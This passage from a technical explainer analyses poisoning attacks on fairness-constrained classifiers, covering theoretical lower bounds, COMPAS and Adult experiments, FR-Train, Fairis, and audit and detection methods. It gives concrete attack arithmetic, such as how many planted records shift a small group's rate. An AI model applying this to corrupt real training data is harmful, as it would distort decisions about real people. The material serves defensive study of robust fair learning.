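Blum and colleagues replied with more optimistic results for learners that can randomise. Such a learner takes an ordinary classifier h and chooses two probabilities, p and q, for each group. For each person, it follows h with probability 1 − p; otherwise, it ignores the features and predicts "positive" with probability q.

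They also study a different task, in which the learner must equalise the groups' rates exactly on the *poisoned* data. They ask how much accuracy it then loses on real people, compared with the best fair classifier in the original family. They assume that a fair classifier exists, that positives are not too rare within any group, and that data are unlimited. The loss depends heavily on the fairness rule.

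| Rule | Accuracy loss in the worst case | Size of the small group in the hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Order α | Any |
| Calibration | At most order α | Any |
| Equal opportunity | Order √α | About √α |
| Equalized odds | Constant | At most α |
| Predictive parity | Constant | At most α |

A "constant" loss does not shrink towards zero as α does. In these cases, the small group shrinks along with α, so the adversary always has enough records to overwhelm it.

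**Demographic parity.** Suppose a classifier accepts half of each group in a population of 1,000, and the smaller group has 200 people. The adversary adds 100 fake people to the smaller group, all of whom the classifier rejects, so the group's measured acceptance rate falls from 50% to 33%. The learner can restore the rate to 50% by accepting, at random, a quarter of those the classifier would reject in that group. This changes the decision for 25 real people, or 2.5% of the population.

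The same cancellation happens in general. The poison can move a group's rate by order α/P, but the group contains only a share P of the people, so correcting the rate changes decisions for a share of order α of all people. Blum and colleagues prove an upper limit of 2α/(1 − α) on the unavoidable loss, which is 20 points at ε = 0.10. This is of the same order as the loss without a fairness constraint.

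However, the repaired classifier is fair only on the poisoned data. In the example, it accepts 62.5% of the real people in the smaller group and 50% of those in the larger, a true gap of 0.125. The theorem bounds the loss of accuracy but not the unfairness to real people.

**Equal opportunity** requires the learner to equalize true positive rates across groups, but the learner does not know who is positive when it makes a prediction. Suppose 1% of the data is poison, the smaller group has 10% of the people, and half of each group is positive. In a training set of 10,000, the smaller group has 495 genuine positives and 495 genuine negatives. The adversary adds 100 examples to this group that are labeled positive but look exactly like its negatives. A classifier that is correct on all the genuine data now has a measured true positive rate of 83% in the smaller group and 100% in the larger.

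The learner can raise the first rate by accepting everyone in the smaller group, which produces 495 false positives and lowers accuracy by 5 points. Or it can reject 17% of the larger group's positives, which lowers accuracy by 7.6 points. Mixing the two gives a loss in between, so 1% poison lowers accuracy by at least 5 points, about five times the loss without a fairness constraint.

If the smaller group had 5% of the people, the learner would lose only 2.5 points by giving up on it. If it had 20%, the poison would move its rate less, and the learner would lose 3.7 points by lowering the larger group's rate to match. In general, the loss from giving up on the smaller group is proportional to its share r, and the loss from lowering the larger group's rate is proportional to α/r. The adversary does best where the two losses are about equal, at r = √α, and the loss is then of order √α.

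**Equalized odds.** If the smaller group makes up no more than a share α of the population, the adversary can copy every record in it and give each copy the opposite label. Every combination of features in the group then occurs equally often among positives and negatives. Any classifier, randomised or not, therefore has the same true positive rate and false positive rate there, say p. Equalized odds requires both rates to be p in the larger group too. If half of that group is positive, its error rate is

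$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\,p=\tfrac12$$

which is no better than tossing a coin. A tolerance helps very little. With a tolerance of δ, the larger group's true positive rate can be at most p + δ and its false positive rate at least p − δ, so the error rate is still at least ½ − δ. At δ = 0.1, that is 40%.

**Predictive parity** requires that positive predictions be correct equally often in every group. The same copying attack works against it. The attack makes exactly half of the positive predictions in the smaller group correct, whomever the classifier picks, so to satisfy the rule, half of those in the larger group must be wrong. The learner cannot avoid this by making no positive predictions in the smaller group, because the rule requires some in both groups.

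A calibrated classifier gives each person a probability, and 60% of the people who get a score of 60% are positive. As a fairness rule, calibration must hold within each group separately, so the learner can adjust one group's scores without changing the other's. Poisoning moves a score by at most the fraction of poisoned data among the people who receive it, and these shifts add up to at most order α over the whole population.

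The adversary can still ruin the scores in a very small group by making every member's outcome look 50% likely, but the damage does not spread to the other group. When Blum and colleagues also require each score to be equally common in both groups, the larger group's members must receive scores of 50% too, and the loss becomes constant again. Fair learners are fragile in these examples because the fairness requirement links the groups, so damage to a tiny group spreads to a large one.

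Group DRO aims to minimise the error of the worst-off group, and this goal has a related weakness. Blum and colleagues note informally that if a group's share of the data is about α, an adversary can always keep the error rate in that group high, so no learner can come close to the best worst-group error on clean data.

### Did the earlier theorems show a constant loss of accuracy?

In Konstantinov and Lampert's theorems, the excess error is never more than α/(1 − α), which shrinks to zero as α does. The excess unfairness can stay large even for small α, and reaches its maximum of 1 once α is comparable to the small group's share. Blum and colleagues summarise this work as proving that a learner restricted to a fixed family of classifiers suffers a constant loss of accuracy under both demographic parity and equal opportunity, but the theorems do not include that result.

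The confusion probably arose because "constant" has two meanings here. When Konstantinov and Lampert write that the adversary can keep the learner "a constant away from optimality", they mean that more data will not close the gap. In the later paper's notation, a constant loss is one that does not depend on α.

The summary is nevertheless correct for the task that Blum and colleagues set. Suppose the family contains one accurate, fair classifier and one that rejects everybody. A single well-placed poisoned record can make the accurate classifier's measured rates differ slightly between groups. A learner that must match the rates exactly and cannot randomise then has to choose the classifier that rejects everybody, so its loss is large however small α is. A tolerance of δ prevents this until the adversary can move a rate by more than δ.

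The two sets of results are compatible because one concerns how unfair and inaccurate the classifier really is when the learner may trade fairness against accuracy, while the other concerns how much accuracy the learner gives up to look perfectly fair on poisoned data. Randomising greatly reduces this loss of accuracy under demographic parity, but it does not guarantee that real people receive equal treatment.

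### How much randomness does a learner need?

Random predictions are hard to defend in court or in a hospital, because two people with identical records could receive different decisions. *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift* (Agarwal, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) shows that very little randomness may be enough. (Sushant Agarwal is not the Agarwal of the reductions method.) The paper studies the most accurate of all possible fair classifiers for a population whose probabilities are known exactly.

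Without a fairness constraint, a small change in the population changes the best classifier's accuracy by at most a proportional amount. With a constraint, this no longer holds for classifiers that always give the same prediction for the same features. Such a classifier must accept everyone with a given set of features or no one, so it can't adjust its rates gradually, and a slight change in the population can make it impossible to match the groups' rates exactly. If classifiers can randomise their predictions, the best fair classifiers for two similar populations again have similar accuracy under demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality (equal false positive rates).

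The best randomised classifier needs to randomise on at most one point, meaning one combination of features. Everyone else gets a fixed prediction. But if many people share that combination, all of them could get random predictions. The lay summary of *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift* still advises caution about randomness in critical decisions.

Randomness also helps when there is no fairness constraint. In the example with 100 identical people and 100 contradictory copies, a learner that tosses a coin for each of them is wrong about 50 on average, instead of risking all 100. Blanc proves that this factor of two is available in general. The best achievable error under malicious noise is

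$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

and an efficient algorithm reaches it with a reasonable amount of data. The best earlier method with comparable data needs, from 1999, achieved 6/7 of the deterministic limit instead of 1/2. The new algorithm predicts by majority votes among classifiers in the family, with some randomness over which ones vote. Simply picking one classifier from the family at random cannot reach the optimum.

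Part of the same work connects robustness to a fairness condition called multiaccuracy. Suppose labels y are −1 or 1 and a predictor $\bar h$ gives each person a score between them. The predictor is multiaccurate for a family of functions c if

$$\mathbb E\big[c(x)\,(y-\bar h(x))\big]\le\tau\quad\text{for every } c$$

where τ is a small error allowance. If the family includes functions that pick out protected groups, each group's average score has to be close to its average label. Blanc shows that, for classifiers c, this is the same condition as being robust to corrupted labels. Rearranging the inequality gives

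$$P[h(x)\ne c(x)]\ \le\ P[y\ne c(x)]+\frac{\tau}{2}$$

where h makes random predictions according to the scores. Whichever classifier in the family is the true one, h disagrees with it hardly more often than the recorded labels do. If an adversary has corrupted a fraction α of the labels, the error is therefore at most about α, half of what a learner with fixed predictions can guarantee.

Multiaccuracy differs from the fairness rules that the COMPAS learners followed. It compares each group's scores with that group's own labels, as calibration does, and never requires one group's rate to match another's. Small groups are still a problem, because the allowed difference between a group's average score and average label is τ divided by the group's share. With τ = 0.01 and a share of 7.2%, that is 0.14 on the scale from −1 to 1, or 7 percentage points of probability. The comparison also uses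 the recorded labels, so if most of a small group's labels are false, a multiaccurate predictor will match the false ones.

### How close is COMPAS to the worst case?

The lower bounds describe problems that theorists built to be as hard as possible, so they do not predict the damage on an ordinary dataset. The hardest cases need a group about as small as the corruption. An adversary using the copying attack against equalized odds on the cleaned COMPAS data would have to duplicate all of the roughly 838 people in the smaller group, at ε = 0.40. Chang and colleagues' attacker brought the fair models close to constant prediction with half as many records, because it could concentrate on the one small cell of positives instead of the whole group.

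The copying attack also requires people with identical features and opposite labels. An adversary who can invent records can easily create such examples, but one restricted to genuine records has to find them.

The square-root result is not very informative at the contamination levels in the experiments. At α = 9.1%, √α is 0.30, and the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. If the constant were 1, the loss of 30 points would reduce an excellent COMPAS classifier to roughly the level of constant prediction. The result is more informative about small amounts of poison, where √α is much larger than α.

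The remedy of randomised predictions was already in place during the COMPAS attacks, since all of the fair learners that Chang and colleagues attacked used them. However, those learners had to satisfy equalized odds, for which randomisation gives no guarantee.

In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, the post-processing method lost 6.9 points under demographic parity and 15.3 points under equalized odds. The first loss is below the 10 points that an adversary can force on a learner with fixed predictions and no fairness constraint, and the second is above it. The theory would suggest this order, but results at one level of contamination on one dataset cannot confirm how the losses grow with α.

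All these lower bounds also assume that the learner has a single dataset and no way to tell which records are genuine. In the example with two populations, one verified record of type 3 or type 4 would be enough to identify the right classifier.

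## How can a fair learner be protected without abandoning small groups?

A developer can do better than these lower bounds by adding information, such as records with a verified origin. An easier option is to make the learner less responsive to a gap in a small cell, but this also weakens the correction that honest members of the cell need.

### Counting the records that would move each rate

A developer can find out which cells are easy to poison before training a fair model. Suppose a cell has n records and a classifier is right about a share T of them. Adding k records that it gets wrong lowers the measured rate to Tn/(n + k), so lowering the rate by an amount s takes

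$$k=\frac{s\,n}{T-s}$$

added records. (If T is below one half, raising the rate takes fewer records, and 1 − T replaces T in the formula.) The table gives the result for s = 0.1 and T = 0.95, using the average cell sizes in the training sets of Chang and colleagues.

| Cell | COMPAS: records | COMPAS: added records needed | Adult: records | Adult: added records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group, negative | 602 | 71 | 7,460 | 878 |
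| Larger group, positive | 671 | 79 | 2,540 | 299 |
| Smaller group, negative | 686 | 81 | 4,970 | 585 |
| Smaller group, positive | 152 | 18 | 400 | 48 |

Adult is seven times as large as COMPAS, but an attacker needs 48 records to move the rate in its smallest cell, only 30 more than in COMPAS. Those 48 records are 0.3% of the training set. A real audit would replace 0.95 with the rate measured in each cell, then compare the result with the number of records that any one source supplies. If one office contributes 20 records to the smallest COMPAS cell, it could create a false gap of 0.1 by itself. The audit changes neither the data nor the model, so it does not disadvantage honest members of the cell.

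### Verified records for the smallest cells

Collecting more honest records makes a cell's rate harder to shift, but only in proportion to the cell's size. The smallest COMPAS cell would need 519 more records for its rate to be as hard to shift as that of the larger group's positives. To keep 211 planted records from shifting its rate by more than 0.1, it would need about 1,790 honest records, nearly as many as the whole training set has now. More data can therefore protect a small cell from a few bad records, but not from an attack at ε = 0.10.

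Checking where the records came from may be more practical. After that attack the cell holds 363 records, 16% of the training set, so a developer could check all of them without checking everything else. Every record in adversarial sampling is true, so the developer has to control how records enter the dataset as well as verify them, for example by drawing the cell's members at random from a complete court register. Chang and colleagues' experiment suggests how much random selection could help. The learner with δ = 0.01 lost 4.3 points of accuracy when 211 records were drawn at random from the attacker's pool, compared with 20.4 points when Algorithm 2 chose them.

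Records that fail verification are a harder problem. Deleting the records of 50 honest people from the smallest COMPAS cell because their paperwork is incomplete would reduce the number of records an attacker needs from 18 to 12. It would also repeat the mistake made by defences against poisoning that remove minority records as outliers.

### Making the learner less sensitive

A developer who cannot improve the data can change the learner's settings. Experiments have tested a looser tolerance and a different fairness rule against attacks. The arguments below for a lower cap on the multipliers and a minimum cell size are inferences from the arithmetic.

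On COMPAS, a learner with a looser fairness tolerance δ kept more of its accuracy under attack. Under Algorithm 2's sampling attack at ε = 0.10, the learner with δ = 0.1 kept 80.6% accuracy and the learner with δ = 0.01 kept 73.1%. When the attacker could also flip labels, the figures were 77.6% and 71.0%. On clean data, however, the looser learner reduced the test gap only two-thirds as much as the strict learner did.

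A looser tolerance also delays the learner's reaction, but no reasonable tolerance is wide enough to withstand a large attack. Poison at ε = 0.10 can move the smallest cell's rate by up to 0.58 under Blum and colleagues' limit, and a tolerance that wide would permit almost any unfairness. A tolerance of 0.12 is enough if the attacker controls only 1% of the data.

The reductions method caps the sum of its multipliers at B. If all of B goes towards raising the smaller group's true positive rate, the cost adjustment for the larger group's positives is B/p, where p is the share of all records that are positive. On clean COMPAS data, p is 0.39. Setting B just below 0.39 would keep that adjustment below 1, so the learner would never train on the larger group's positives with flipped labels. Records in the smallest cell could still reach a weight of about 5.4, well above the 1.9 that was enough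 in the example from Blum and Stangl.

This compromise gives up the assurance of fairness. The method guarantees only that violations exceed the tolerance by no more than roughly 1/B, and for B = 0.39 that is more than the largest possible gap, so a serious real gap could persist. The larger group's positives could also end up with weights close to zero, in which case similar-looking negatives would still outweigh them. Chang and colleagues left the method's settings at their defaults, so their results don't show how a lower cap would perform.

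The audit formula can also be rearranged to give a minimum cell size. If an attacker could plant k records and the allowed gap is δ, the cell needs at least k(T − δ)/δ honest people. For 50 planted records, δ = 0.1 and T = 0.95, that is 425, slightly more than the number of high-earning women in the Adult training set. Dropping the constraint for a cell that is too small would leave it to ERM, whose behavior the constraint was meant to correct. It is therefore safer to treat a shortfall as a signal to collect more data than as a reason to exclude the group.

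Using demographic parity as the fairness rule offers some protection because it averages over whole groups, which are harder to shift. If a classifier correctly classifies 95% of the records in each COMPAS cell, shifting the smaller group's rate of positive predictions by 0.1 takes about 122 planted records, compared with 18 for its true positive rate. The theory for randomised classifiers and the results of the online attacks on COMPAS also favour demographic parity over equalized odds.

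Demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier when the groups' true rates differ, and it does not correct for missing positives in Blum and Stangl's simplest case. A developer who switches to it for security may end up with a fairness rule that does not fit the problem.

### FR-Train and its clean validation set

Other methods change the training process. *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) combines a classifier with two discriminators, models that learn to tell two kinds of data apart. The fairness discriminator receives the classifier's prediction for a person and estimates the person's group. If it can do no better than chance, the predictions are independent of group, a condition called demographic parity.

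The robustness discriminator needs a small validation set that the developer trusts. It receives a person's features and group together with a label, and estimates whether the record came from the training set or the validation set. For training records, the label is the classifier's current prediction. For validation records, it is the trusted label. If poison has distorted the classifier, its predictions will disagree with the trusted labels of similar people, and the discriminator can separate the two sets. The classifier minimises

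$$L_1+\lambda_1L_2+\lambda_2L_3$$

where $L_1$ is its ordinary loss, and $L_2$ and $L_3$ measure how well the fairness and robustness discriminators do. The fixed numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each counts. FR-Train also uses the second discriminator's output as a weight on each training record, so that records resembling the clean data count for more. It phases these weights in during training because the early estimates are unreliable.

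Roh and colleagues attacked it by flipping the labels of 10% of the training records, all from one sex, choosing the flips that would lower accuracy most. The table gives results on clean test data before and after the attack, with a validation set 5% as large as the training set. "Ratio" is the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's, so 1 means demographic parity.

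| Method | COMPAS: ratio | COMPAS: accuracy (%) | Adult: ratio | Adult: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.47 → 0.45 | 67.4 → 63.1 | 0.33 → 0.19 | 84.7 → 81.9 |
| Fairness Constraints | 0.78 → 0.79 | 68.2 → 61.2 | 0.83 → 0.74 | 82.6 → 80.1 |
| Label Bias Correction | 0.87 → 0.84 | 67.1 → 67.1 | 0.83 → 0.76 | 82.5 → 79.2 |
| Adversarial Debiasing | 0.85 → 0.81 | 68.0 → 57.0 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 76.7 → 56.3 |
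| FR-Train | 0.84 → 0.85 | 67.6 → 67.0 | 0.83 → 0.85 | 82.4 → 80.9 |

FR-Train lost little accuracy on either dataset, but the runs in the table were better than typical. Over ten random seeds, its accuracy after the attack averaged 65.3% on COMPAS and 79.6% on Adult. The COMPAS average is lower than the accuracy of Label Bias Correction, a reweighting method that has no defence against poisoning but was as accurate after the attack as before it.

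Both uses of the robustness discriminator improved accuracy. On poisoned COMPAS data, accuracy rose from 58.0% without the discriminator to 62.4% with it, and to 67.0% when the record weights were added. Cleaning the data before training for fairness worked less well. On an artificial dataset, one such combination reached 52.9% accuracy, while the same fair learner reached 76.0% without any cleaning.

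The small group did well under FR-Train in these tests. After the attack on Adult, FR-Train found 272 of the 385 high-earning women in the test set (71%), while Fairness Constraints found 147 when a robust method weighted the data first. But FR-Train found only 37% of high-earning men, a side effect of demographic parity, which raises positive predictions for women and holds them down for men.

The validation set is the weak point, because it contains the fewest people from the small cells, which need them most. Five per cent of Chang and colleagues' COMPAS training set would be about 106 records, and the discriminator would have to learn what honest members of the smallest cell look like from eight of them. A developer could deliberately include more people from that cell, but the discriminator compares the validation set's proportions with the training data's, and the two would no longer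 match.

Trusted labels are also hard to obtain. Roh and colleagues paid online workers three cents an answer to guess each person's label from the listed features, and averaged up to 11 guesses. These labels were about as accurate as a logistic regression, which was right 65.9% of the time on COMPAS, so about a third of the "clean" COMPAS labels were probably wrong. Replacing the workers' labels with the real ones raised accuracy only from 67.0% to 67.4%, although the fairness ratio improved from 0.85 to 0.90. Such guesses could still build the workers' stereotypes about a group into the data the method treats as clean.

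These results do not cover adversarial sampling. Flipped labels contradict the trusted labels of similar people, whereas genuine records from a rare part of the population may resemble a few validation records and so pass as clean. Anyone who could poison the validation set would also control what the method counts as clean.

### When the recorded group may be false

An attacker may also change the protected attribute. *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) considers an adversary that sees the whole training set, picks any α fraction of the records, and changes their recorded groups arbitrarily. This adversary is stronger in one respect than the one in the malicious noise model, which cannot choose the records it corrupts.

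The method keeps the measured fairness stable by considering only classifiers that give the relevant outcome to at least a minimum share, m, of the population in every group. For demographic parity that outcome is a positive prediction, and for equal opportunity it is a correct positive prediction. To see why the minimum helps, suppose a smaller group has 200 people, a larger group has 800, and a classifier accepts half of the larger group. An adversary records five accepted people from the larger group as members of the smaller one. If the classifier accepted 10 people in the smaller group, its acceptance rate there rises from 5% to 7.3%, and the ratio between the groups' rates rises by nearly half. If it accepted 100, the ratio changes by about 3%.

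The developer has to know a value of m that the best fair classifier meets. The resulting classifier's error rate is within about 2α of the best fair classifier's, and its fairness ratio falls short of the target by at most order α/m. Celis and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the accuracy loss below α in general, and that substantially better fairness would require much lower accuracy. The guarantees also hold if the adversary can change features and labels.

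They also prove that without a minimum, even a tiny amount of corruption rules out any useful guarantee on both accuracy and fairness. In the simplest case, a group has fewer members than the adversary can relabel. The adversary can then replace the group's entire recorded membership, leaving no information in the data about the real members.

The smallest groups get little from the theorem in practice. On cleaned COMPAS data, a classifier that is right about 95% of the smallest cell gives correct positive predictions to 6.8% of the population, so m can be at most 0.068. The theorem bounds the shortfall in the fairness ratio by

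$$\frac{8\alpha\tau}{m-2\alpha}$$

where τ is the target ratio. For τ = 0.8, this is about 0.10 if the adversary changes 0.1% of the records, which is two people. At 1%, it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

The method did better in tests than this bound suggests. Celis and colleagues changed the recorded sex in 3.5% of the COMPAS training records, using two attacks they describe as not worst-case. Their classifier reached demographic-parity ratios of 0.92 and 0.91, but with only 60% to 61% accuracy, while an unconstrained classifier had a ratio of 0.80 and 67% accuracy. Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method reached a ratio of 0.87 with 65% accuracy under one attack, and 0.83 with 58% under the other.

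A small sample of verified group labels can help too. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) prove that a model which meets a fairness constraint on the recorded groups violates it on any true group by at most the distance between the true and recorded distributions of that group's members. If the group's total size is recorded correctly, this distance is no larger than the share of its members whose recorded group is wrong. Twenty mislabelled members therefore allow a violation of up to 0.1 in a group of 200, but only 0.01 in a group of 2,000.

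One of their remedies requires the fairness constraint to hold for every distribution within distance γ of the recorded one. This guarantees fairness for the true groups but may sacrifice more accuracy than necessary. The other uses an auxiliary sample that needs to list only each person's true and recorded group, not their features or labels. In two case studies, both remedies met the constraints on the true groups on average.

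### Robust versions of distributionally robust training

Training for the worst-off group puts extra weight on corrupted data, as the attacks on JTT and GEORGE showed. Two recent theoretical results limit the harm, but neither solves the problem of a small poisoned cell.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) studies training for a future population that may differ from the present one by a limited average distance. Its goal differs from that of group DRO, and its method uses no group labels. The adversary may replace any fraction α of the training records. For linear models with suitable losses, the method comes within order √α of the best worst-case loss. At each training step, it computes a weighted average of the records' features with a robust estimator that a few extreme records cannot move far.

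The proof treats up to a fraction of order α of the honest records as outliers, because this does not change the order of the error. This is a serious drawback for small groups. With α at 9.1%, the method could in principle ignore the entire smallest cell in the cleaned COMPAS data, which makes up 7.2% of the records, and still meet the guarantee.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, do study group DRO. Their model is a single artificial neuron, which adds up weighted features and passes the total through a fixed function. The adversary may corrupt labels arbitrarily, but the features and the group records must be correct. The algorithm finds parameters $\hat w$ that satisfy

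$$\|\hat w-w_*\|^2\le C\cdot\text{OPT}+\epsilon$$

where $w_*$ is the best parameter vector for the worst-case mix of groups, C is a constant, ϵ is a chosen precision, and OPT is the squared error of $w_*$ on its worst group.

OPT includes the false labels, so if an attacker corrupts most of a small group's labels, even the best neuron has a large error on that group, and the guarantee becomes weak for every group. The theorem also requires the same number of records from each group, however small the group is. Because of these conditions and the restriction to a single neuron, the result is only a first step towards a defence for group DRO.

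### Limiting a biased client's influence

In federated learning, the server cannot inspect the clients' records, but it can decide how much each client's update counts. *Fairis*, the August 2026 proposal by Trivedi and colleagues, bases that decision on each client's equal-opportunity gap. Client k measures the gap $F_k$ of its own model on its own data, and the server gives it the weight

$$\omega_k=\frac{\eta-F_k}{\sum_j(\eta-F_j)}$$

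where η is a number slightly above 1. With η = 1.01, an attacker with a gap of 0.55 and two honest clients with gaps of 0.20 and 0.30 would get weights of 0.23, 0.41 and 0.36.

Under the formula, a client's weight is highest when its gap is zero and falls as the gap grows, but never reaches zero. The server also limits the size of every update, because an attacker could otherwise make up for a small weight by sending a very large update.

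The evidence is mixed. On a Taiwanese credit dataset with three clients, the weight of an attacker whose accuracy stayed within 0.04 of normal fell from one-third to 0.20 or 0.15, depending on the strength of the attack. On the Adult dataset, attackers of the same strengths received slightly more than a third, because honest clients already had large gaps and the attacker looked comparatively fair. Reducing the attacker's weight also did not reliably help honest clients. On the Taiwanese data, their gaps stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 under every method.

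Fairis assumes that every client reports its gap honestly, but a client willing to poison the model has a reason to lie. Local gaps can also be misleading even when every client is honest. Suppose one client has 99 qualified people from group A and one from group B, and its model accepts them all. Another has one qualified person from A and 99 from B, and its model rejects them all. Both report a gap of 0, but the gap over all 200 people is 0.98.

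Protecting the learner also disadvantages honest clients that serve small groups. A gap measured on a few people is noisy, and the server cannot distinguish a client with a difficult population from an attacker. The guaranteed positive weight may be too small to matter. In one test on German credit records, the attacker's weight was 0.005, and an honest client with the same score would have received no more.

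### Warning signs during and after training

Practitioners can watch for a multiplier that keeps growing. If one is still rising when training ends, the learner has not found a way to close the gap without losing much accuracy. A useful threshold is a cost adjustment above 1 for the larger group's positives, because that is where their labels flip. The cause may be something other than poisoning, such as a type of model that cannot fit the smaller group. Practitioners can then inspect the heavily weighted records that the model still gets wrong and trace where they came from. A person can do this by hand for a cell the size of the smallest one in COMPAS.

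Another sign is that the larger group's accuracy falls as the learner meets the constraint. Some loss is normal, so it helps to train models at two tolerances and compare their accuracy on trusted data. On clean COMPAS data, tightening the tolerance δ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered overall accuracy by half a point. After Algorithm 2's sampling attack, the same change lowered it by 7.5 points, and the larger group lost more than the smaller one. With random hard cases in the data, the drop was 3.3 points, so a moderate loss may come from poor data rather than an attacker.

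The most direct sign of poisoning is a fairness gap that closes on the training data but not on trusted test data. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the exactly fair learner's test gap on clean COMPAS data averaged 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs, so an alarm set at 0.15 would rarely have gone off without an attack. The alarm would have detected nearly every run of Algorithm 2 (gap 0.53 ± 0.05) but missed some runs of Algorithm 1 (0.25 ± 0.13).

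An attack that greatly lowers accuracy can leave only a small gap, as Algorithm 2's labelling attack did on Adult, so the practitioner has to check both accuracy and the gap. The trusted data must come from a source the attacker cannot influence and must include enough people in the smallest cell. With 38 people, as in the COMPAS test sets, a true positive rate of 80% has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Each rate is an average within one cell, so the trusted sample need not match the population's proportions. Most of the effort can therefore go into finding more people from the smallest cell.
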